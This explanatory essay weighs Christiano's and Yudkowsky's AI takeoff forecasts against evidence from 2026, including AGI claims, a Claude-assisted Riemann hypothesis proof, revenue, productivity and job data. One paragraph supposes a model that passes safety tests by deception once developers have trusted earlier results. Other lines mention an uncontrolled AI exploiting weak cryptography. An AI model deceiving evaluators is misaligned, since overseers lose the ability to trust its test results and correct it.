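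If the chance of a catastrophe is 10% a year, the total chance over ten years is about 65%. Suppose ten separate improvements each remove a tenth of the remaining risk. None of them is pivotal, but together they cut the yearly chance to about 3.5% and the ten-year chance to about 30%. If the danger lasts for 50 years, however, even 3.5% a year gives a total chance of more than 80%. Small contributions therefore need to keep growing or buy time for something that ends the danger. Yudkowsky instead expects the danger to grow, because every year more people will have enough computing power to build a dangerous system.

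Christiano also thought that AI would become very useful before it became catastrophically dangerous. It would help in small ways by suggesting ideas, spotting problems in them and proposing changes well before it could double the pace of AI research. By the time it could double that pace, it could also greatly speed up safety research. He expected developers to train AI on small tasks with quick results and then combine these abilities in large projects, with many people involved at first. AI would then not have to leap from safe practice to designing microscopic machines, as Yudkowsky imagined. Christiano also pointed out that a developer strong enough to burn all the chips would be strong enough to rule the world, and that governments would treat it as a threat to their existence.

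A writer who reread *AGI Ruin* in 2026 judged that the four years since had fit Christiano's views much better than Yudkowsky's. Developers do train models on huge numbers of short tasks, and scientists do use them as collaborators. METR's measurements of AI research at Anthropic also fit Christiano's order of events, since the pace of research had roughly doubled by October 2026 and no catastrophe had come first. The same writer thought that governments could stop the most powerful training for more than two years if they were serious, because it needs vast computing centres and the cooperation of many thousands of people. That would leave more time than Yudkowsky supposed.

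Recent events give some support to the idea of many small contributions. Engineers who replace weak cryptography remove one opportunity that a later, uncontrolled AI might have used. The July break-ins showed a danger that had been mostly hypothetical, and the companies tightened their tests in response. But both examples also support Yudkowsky's point that useful abilities can rarely be used only for good. The ability to find flaws can be used to repair them or to exploit them, and a developer that keeps its discoveries secret does not stop the next developer from making the same ones.

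Commenters on the 2026 reassessment disagreed about whether safety research is keeping up. One argued that AI is best at work with quick, clear results, such as programming, and that most of this work makes AI stronger. Making a much more capable system safe also takes ideas that nobody can check quickly, and current models are poor at producing those. Another replied that the published results of automated safety research were already stronger than those of automated research on making AI more capable. Safety experiments often need far less computing, so AI researchers can try more of them for the same money. The reply was that these were not central examples of the work needed to make a superintelligence safe. The second commenter disagreed, and thought that today's automated research could help automate the work that is harder to check.

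Another objection is that danger, like usefulness, can increase suddenly even while ability improves steadily, as Christiano correctly predicted it would. Developers may find one model after another safe and reasonably conclude that their methods work, until a slightly stronger model is able to pass the tests by deception. The contributions made before then still count, but nobody can be sure from the earlier results that they will be enough.

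Christiano now seems to think a slow takeoff is less likely than he did in 2021, when he considered it about twice as likely as a fast one. In 2026, a commenter who had spoken to him a few days earlier reported that he gave it a 40% chance, by his own definition of a slow takeoff. A fast takeoff would leave people fewer years in which weak AI could help them prepare for strong AI.

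## How large has the effect of the general AI systems built so far been?

Some people think the first general AI systems are already in use. If they are right, we can look at what these systems have done and rely less on comparisons with bombs and steam engines.

### Who thinks general AI is here?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and described it as the start of "the AGI era". Greg Brockman, the company's president, said that in his personal view "we're there". Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. OpenAI sells the model and Nvidia sells the chips, so both men had a commercial interest in making these claims. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. Researchers have never agreed on one.

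Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks that AGI came several years earlier, with the first large language models. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reports his argument that a system's generality is separate from its skill. A pocket calculator is far better than any person at arithmetic, but it can do little else. The first language models were barely articulate, but people could ask them to do almost anything. To predict the next word of any text, a system has to learn grammar and a good deal about the world, so it picks up abilities that nobody trained it for. On this view, the first general AI was very weak.

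Chen and colleagues, in their Nature article, also conclude that present systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). They ask for comparisons that do not favour human ways of thinking. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, disagrees. In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, he objects that a benchmark measures a particular skill under controlled conditions, so a collection of high scores does not amount to general intelligence.

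Two people who promoted the idea of AGI before companies took it up also have doubts. Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would read far less than a person does and learn more from it, whereas language models consume the whole internet. Ben Goertzel has used Astra and says it does only things he could do himself, but faster. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AGI in 2028 or 2029. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), he thinks AI still can't keep learning from experience, remember dependably or reason consistently.

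Astra's test results give some support to both camps. It scored 97.6% on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but only 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which test practical work. ARC-AGI-3 requires a system to explore unfamiliar environments without instructions and work out what the goal is. Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard software, and 99.9% after a small software change that let it keep its reasoning from one step to the next.

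There is a strong case that these systems are general if the standard is breadth, but a weak one if the standard is expert work on projects that last for months, for the reasons Hassabis gives. People who accept the first standard can treat present systems as a test of what weak general AI does, while those who insist on the second can treat them as the forerunners that Christiano expected to matter before AGI. The effect of these systems is evidence in the dispute under either standard.

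### How Claude and a mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis

The most impressive achievement of these systems, which Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed in advance, concerns the hypothesis that Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many there are below any given number. If the hypothesis is true, the estimate is never wrong by much more than the square root of that number. Below a trillion, the error would be a few million at most, out of about 38 billion primes. Stated precisely, the hypothesis is that the zeta function, a function of complex numbers, equals zero only at points whose real part is 1/2, apart from some well-understood exceptions.

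Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note on his website on 20 November 2026. He wrote that he believed he had found a proof of the hypothesis by working with Claude, and that the method also proved a broader version of it. He published no readable proof, but he released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

In 1969 Sergei Stepanov proved a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics, using a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge found a substitute, a long chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge says he and Claude had already combined the main ideas in a toy problem, and that he then steered the work towards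 the corresponding setting for the real one. From there, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me". His timeline, which Zvi Mowshowitz describes, runs from a related OpenAI result on 6 October to the broader version of the hypothesis on 16 November, less than six weeks later.

Lean can confirm that an argument proves the theorem stated in the file, but not that this theorem is the Riemann Hypothesis, so the checkers had to verify both the statement and the proof. On 21 November two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified both. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they ran several independent checking programs, two of which come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false argument. Other tools compared Alpöge's statement of the hypothesis with the standard one in the library,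 according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The code was much longer than necessary. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that people soon shortened it to 300,000 lines, and that one version has only 76,000. Mathematicians are still working out why the proof succeeds, and Alpöge admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had contributed. A rival proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, written without AI, was more than 900 pages long but still unfinished when Alpöge made his announcement.

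Hardly anyone expected the Riemann hypothesis to be proved in 2026. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date was in the 2040s in July and 2035 a week before the announcement. About five weeks before the proof, Terence Tao suggested 2050. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that forecasters with strong records gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, a famous list that includes the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of the year. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had imagined an AI that turns the whole solar system into computers to settle the hypothesis. The proof took far less ability than that story suggests.

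### Was the proof automated?

In September 2021 Christiano estimated a one in three chance that the hypothesis would have "an automated proof" before world output grew by 7% a year for a sustained period. That proof now exists, and growth is still far below 7%. In January 2026 the International Monetary Fund forecast world growth of 3.3% for the year.

It is debatable whether the proof was automated. Alpöge chose the approach, and the mathematician Steven Strogatz called him and the AI "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for each Millennium problem, has not decided whether Alpöge can have the prize. Its president says the rules predate AI.

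The objection matters less than it seems to, because something very close to Christiano's event has happened, even if the event itself strictly has not. By Alpöge's own account, Claude took the decisive steps, and two months earlier OpenAI's agents had solved another Millennium problem, about the equations of fluid flow.

The proof is weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view, because even his higher estimate, 65%, was less than twice Christiano's 33%. The higher estimate is fairer to use, since the lower one assumed that the world had only about five years left. Someone who had thought the two views equally likely would multiply the odds for Yudkowsky's by 0.65 ÷ 0.33, or about 2, and so give it a probability of roughly 66%.

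Christiano would probably resist even this. In 2021 he pointed out that researchers already had a fairly obvious method for teaching AI formal mathematics and that it seemed to be working. He also thought 7% growth would come late enough to leave plenty of time for a proof first. Yudkowsky had reservations too, warning that the hypothesis might be an unfair target because existing methods could prove it while they were still far from general AI. He hoped a proof would come early, so that he could point to it while there were still a year or two left (Christiano and colleagues).

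Yudkowsky compared the announcement to a private company reporting that it had produced a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. A weapon needs about 90%, so the material is not immediately deadly. But most of the enrichment work comes at the beginning, and the same machines can do the rest. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything that developers can reliably test, which he thinks includes making AI better at building AI.

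In 2021 he suspected that the proof might have little to do with dangerous AI, and in 2026 he called it the warning sign that people had most often named in advance. Both can be true if he worries more about the training method than the theorem. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that the theorem has no immediate practical use. Proving it does, however, confirm many results that mathematicians had proved only on the assumption that it was true.

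The two men named other signs in the same conversations, and we can now check some of them.

| Sign named in September 2021 | Whose view it would support | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI proves the Riemann hypothesis before world growth reaches 7% | Yudkowsky's | Has happened, with a person steering |
| AI could run a factory that builds factories, but has only mild economic effects | Yudkowsky's | No known system can do this |
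| AI can fully replace programmers, but investment in improving it stays small | Yudkowsky's | People still direct the work, and investment is enormous |
| Developers invest more than $50 billion in a single model | Christiano's | No public figure for one model, but total investment is many times larger |
| Fairly good programmers earn $20 million a year | Christiano's | Has not happened |

### Revenue, growth and productivity

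AI companies have grown much faster than most people forecast. Anthropic's revenue grew about ninefold in 2025 and then tripled in one quarter of 2026, according to *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (2026), and by early May it was approaching $45 billion a year. According to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), forecasters with strong records had expected the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but it reached $100 billion in July.

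World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so $100 billion is less than 0.1% of it. Customers presumably get more value from AI than they pay for, but even five times as much would be only about 0.4% of world output. To raise world growth from 3% to 7%, AI would have to add almost $5 trillion of new output every year.

Investment is much larger than revenue. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend up to $740 billion in total on data centres and other capital in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Christiano said in 2021 that hope of future gains was driving investment in AI, and that this was consistent with his view. That hope is still driving investment, which is now far larger.

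The United States economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, partly because of this building boom, according to Axios' *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. That is fast for a rich country, but a new data centre counts towards output when a company builds it, whether or not the AI it runs is ever useful. Output per hour of work is a better measure of what AI contributes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that it had grown 2.1% from a year earlier, close to the average rate since the 1940s and at the low end of the range over the previous two years.

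Measured productivity could miss some of the effect. A company that spends a year reorganising its work around AI pays for it now and benefits later, and a free chatbot that answers a medical question adds nothing to measured output. These gaps might hide an effect of a few tenths of a percentage point, but they could not hide growth of 7%.

### Jobs

The evidence that AI has affected employment is stronger for young people than for workers in general. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, three Stanford researchers, used payroll records to compare workers of the same age in jobs that AI can do to different degrees. In their 2025 paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, they found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs had fallen by 13% relative to people of the same age in less exposed jobs. In their August 2026 paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment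 Gap for Young...*, the gap was 19%, but they found no widespread loss of jobs.

The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that since late 2022, French companies had cut permanent hiring of young people more in occupations exposed to AI than in others, but that total employment in the exposed occupations had not noticeably fallen. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring, and pointed out that companies were also hiring fewer young people in jobs with little exposure to AI.

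The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated in November 2026 that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict (Axios, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The two groups attribute most of the gap to companies not hiring and name AI as a possible cause.

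The timing casts doubt on AI as the main cause. White-collar employment began to fall in April 2023, when GPT-4 was a month old and few companies had changed how they worked. Interest rates had been rising for a year, and many technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. The Stanford comparison deals with this problem better, because high interest rates should also affect older workers in the same jobs. But companies short of money often stop hiring beginners first, so a gap between younger and older workers doesn't prove that AI caused it.

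Call centres are one of the few industries where the number of jobs has clearly fallen worldwide. The data company Revelio Labs reported in October 2026 that call-centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, which followed more than a decade of growth. If AI caused this decline, its effect is real but slow for an industry that seemed unusually easy to automate.

### What happens to the extra code

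Programming is the best place to look for a large effect, because AI is very good at it and programmers adopted it early. Two studies from 2026 measured output directly.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues) followed 802 developers at a company that had told them to double their output with AI. The number of changes each developer submitted doubled, and the company did not have to undo a larger share of them. This may overstate the increase in work done, because developers who have to submit twice as many changes can split the same work into smaller pieces.

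Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied AI's effect on finished software as well as on coding. MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

Amdahl's law, which limits what extra copies of an AI can do, also makes these figures less puzzling. Suppose that writing code takes up a share c of the work of releasing a program, and that AI makes this part 2.8 times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. Releases then rise by a factor of

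1 / (1 − c + c/2.8)

This equals 1.3 when c is about 0.36. So the two figures are consistent if writing code is a little over a third of the job, and the rest is designing, testing, reviewing and agreeing on what to build. Demand is a further limit. Downloads were flat, and people do not need 30% more programs just because companies release them.

### Three explanations for the small effect

Stanford economist Charles Jones calls the slow parts of such a process weak links, and argues that they will hold back AI's effect on growth for a long time. The arithmetic for a whole economy is like the arithmetic for software. Suppose AI does a fraction a of all work instantly and for free, the people it replaces move to the remaining work, and the economy needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions. Output then rises by a factor of 1/(1 − a).

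| Share of work that AI does | Output compared with before |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times |
| 20% | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 95% | 20 times |

To double output in four years, as in Christiano's slow takeoff, AI would have to automate half of all work in that time. A system that does 2% of all work perfectly adds 2% to output once. The gains are much larger at the bottom of the table, where going from 90% to 95% of work doubles output again. Weak links therefore explain why the first general systems have had a small effect on output, but they also allow for a very sudden effect later, so the whole table is compatible with Yudkowsky's view.

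A second explanation is that people take a long time to use any new technology well. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no level of AI ability will suddenly affect the economy. They contrast AI with the atomic bomb, whose effect was immediate and obvious. A new AI method has to become a product, and companies have to try it and then change their procedures, contracts and training before they gain much from it.

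Electric motors are the standard example of a technology whose large gains came late. American power stations began selling electricity in the early 1880s, but around 1900 motors still supplied less than 5% of the power in factories. Many owners first used one big motor to turn the shafts and belts that a steam engine had turned, and saved little. The large gains came in the 1920s, after engineers had given each machine its own small motor and arranged the machines in the order of the work.

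The growth of AI revenue is a problem for this explanation. In *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, Hilton (2025) put AI revenue at about 0.01% of world output. He noted that even OpenAI projected its revenue to grow only tenfold in four years, which would bring the figure to about 0.1%. About a year later, in July 2026, two companies alone had nearly reached that level. Customers who triple their spending in a quarter are adopting AI quickly. Wang, who runs AI at Meta, wrote after the Riemann proof that "raw intelligence was not the bottleneck" in other fields, and that AI had lacked specific knowledge and context (Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*). He expects AI to automate all of AI research soon.

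However, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mostly about companies reorganising around a tool rather than buying it. Revenue and productivity are both what we would expect if companies are buying AI very quickly and changing their work slowly.

The third explanation is that current systems are strong where a computer can check the answer and much weaker elsewhere. Hilton, an AI safety theorist, predicted in 2025 that AI could be vastly better than people at mathematics for several years while still doing most office jobs worse than they do. A computer can check whether a proof is valid, so developers can train a system on millions of problems without paying anyone to mark them. He thought such training would require a way to generate suitable problems automatically and a reliable way to translate ordinary mathematics into formal language. Feedback on a business plan, by contrast, comes from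 the real world, takes months, and costs money to collect.

His prediction has held up well so far, though the mathematics came sooner than the four to eight years he expected. His argument also explains the gap between Astra's scores on FrontierMath and on practical work better than slow adoption does, because test scores don't depend on whether companies have adopted AI. *Understanding AI* similarly suggests, in discussing the Riemann proof, that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

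Some readers of Hilton's essay doubted that the effects would stay inside mathematics. One suggested that some industries could describe their designs fully in formal terms, but build and test prototypes because that is cheaper than hiring a mathematician for ten years. If a prototype takes six months and $50,000, and an AI can settle the same question mathematically, the industry could go through dozens of designs a day for perhaps $1,000. The reader did not know which industries these might be, but someone replied that protein design could be one, now that AI can largely predict protein structures. Another reader argued that mathematicians often lack good questions rather than proofs, so a machine that proves things would speed up even mathematics less than it seems.

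The most serious reply is about AI research itself, much of which is programming and experiments with measurable results. Hilton deliberately left out the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, and one reader thought that the conclusion depended heavily on this assumption. METR's estimate that AI had helped to double the pace of progress at Anthropic by October 2026 suggests that the reader was right. If so, the uneven abilities of present systems would delay their effect on most of the economy but not on the development of their successors.

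Some economists expect the delay to be very long. Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, gave a median estimate of 2055 to 2060 for when AI would push US economic growth above 5% a year, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*. He thought common sense, physical work and acting independently over long periods were harder problems than the ones AI was solving. Progress in mathematics since then does not refute his view, because he had not expected mathematics to be the obstacle.

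### How each side reads the record

People who expected a gradual takeoff cite the huge investment in AI as evidence. They predicted that weaker systems would become valuable, that investors would put in a lot of money and that progress would be fairly steady, while Yudkowsky did not expect much economic effect before the end. One participant in a 2026 debate thought the investment should double the odds in favour of the gradual view. The estimated effect of the Riemann proof is about as large in the opposite direction, so the two roughly cancel for someone who accepts both estimates.

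Others think Yudkowsky's predictions did well over the same years. One writer argued in 2026 that people in 2021 would have been astonished by today's programming agents, and also by how cheaply anyone could buy them and how little daily life had changed. On this view, life may look normal to most people until it suddenly changes. A critic replied that AI companies' revenue already equaled about 0.4% of American output and was growing at least threefold a year. He thought Christiano had expected revenue to exceed $10 trillion before AI could easily take over the world, and he himself thought it would likely exceed $1 trillion by then. By that forecast, Christiano's figure would be up to ten times too high, but still closer than a prediction of almost no revenue.

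Neither reading settles much, because the two views do not make equally definite predictions about this period. The gradual view predicts a long lead-up with visible effects. The sudden view is compatible with almost anything until AI can improve itself without people, and nobody claims that AI has reached that point. Another participant compared this to a case where Alice thinks something will happen exactly at the end of the year and Bob thinks it is equally likely to happen on any day. Each day without it makes Alice's view a little more likely, but no single day is decisive.

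The dispute also mixes up how fast AI gains ability with how fast the economy grows, and the two rates can differ. A commenter on *Heretical thoughts on AI* pointed out that small economic effects are evidence against a slow takeoff that transforms the economy on the way, but not against a slow rise in ability. The record since 2021 looks most like a slow rise in ability. Ability rose steadily enough for forecasters to draw trend lines, though it often exceeded them, and economic output barely moved.

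In February 2022, Christiano and Yudkowsky recorded forecasts on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano said that if he lost, he might raise his estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%, because losing would suggest that progress depended more on how much effort people put in than on smooth growth in model size. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

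He reportedly now gives a slow takeoff only a 40% chance, which is consistent with that promise, but the figure comes from someone else's account of a private conversation. Judging by the models people were discussing, the account dates from the spring of 2026, months before the Riemann proof. The other 60% includes futures in which world output never doubles within a year, so it need not all be fast takeoff as Yudkowsky imagines it.
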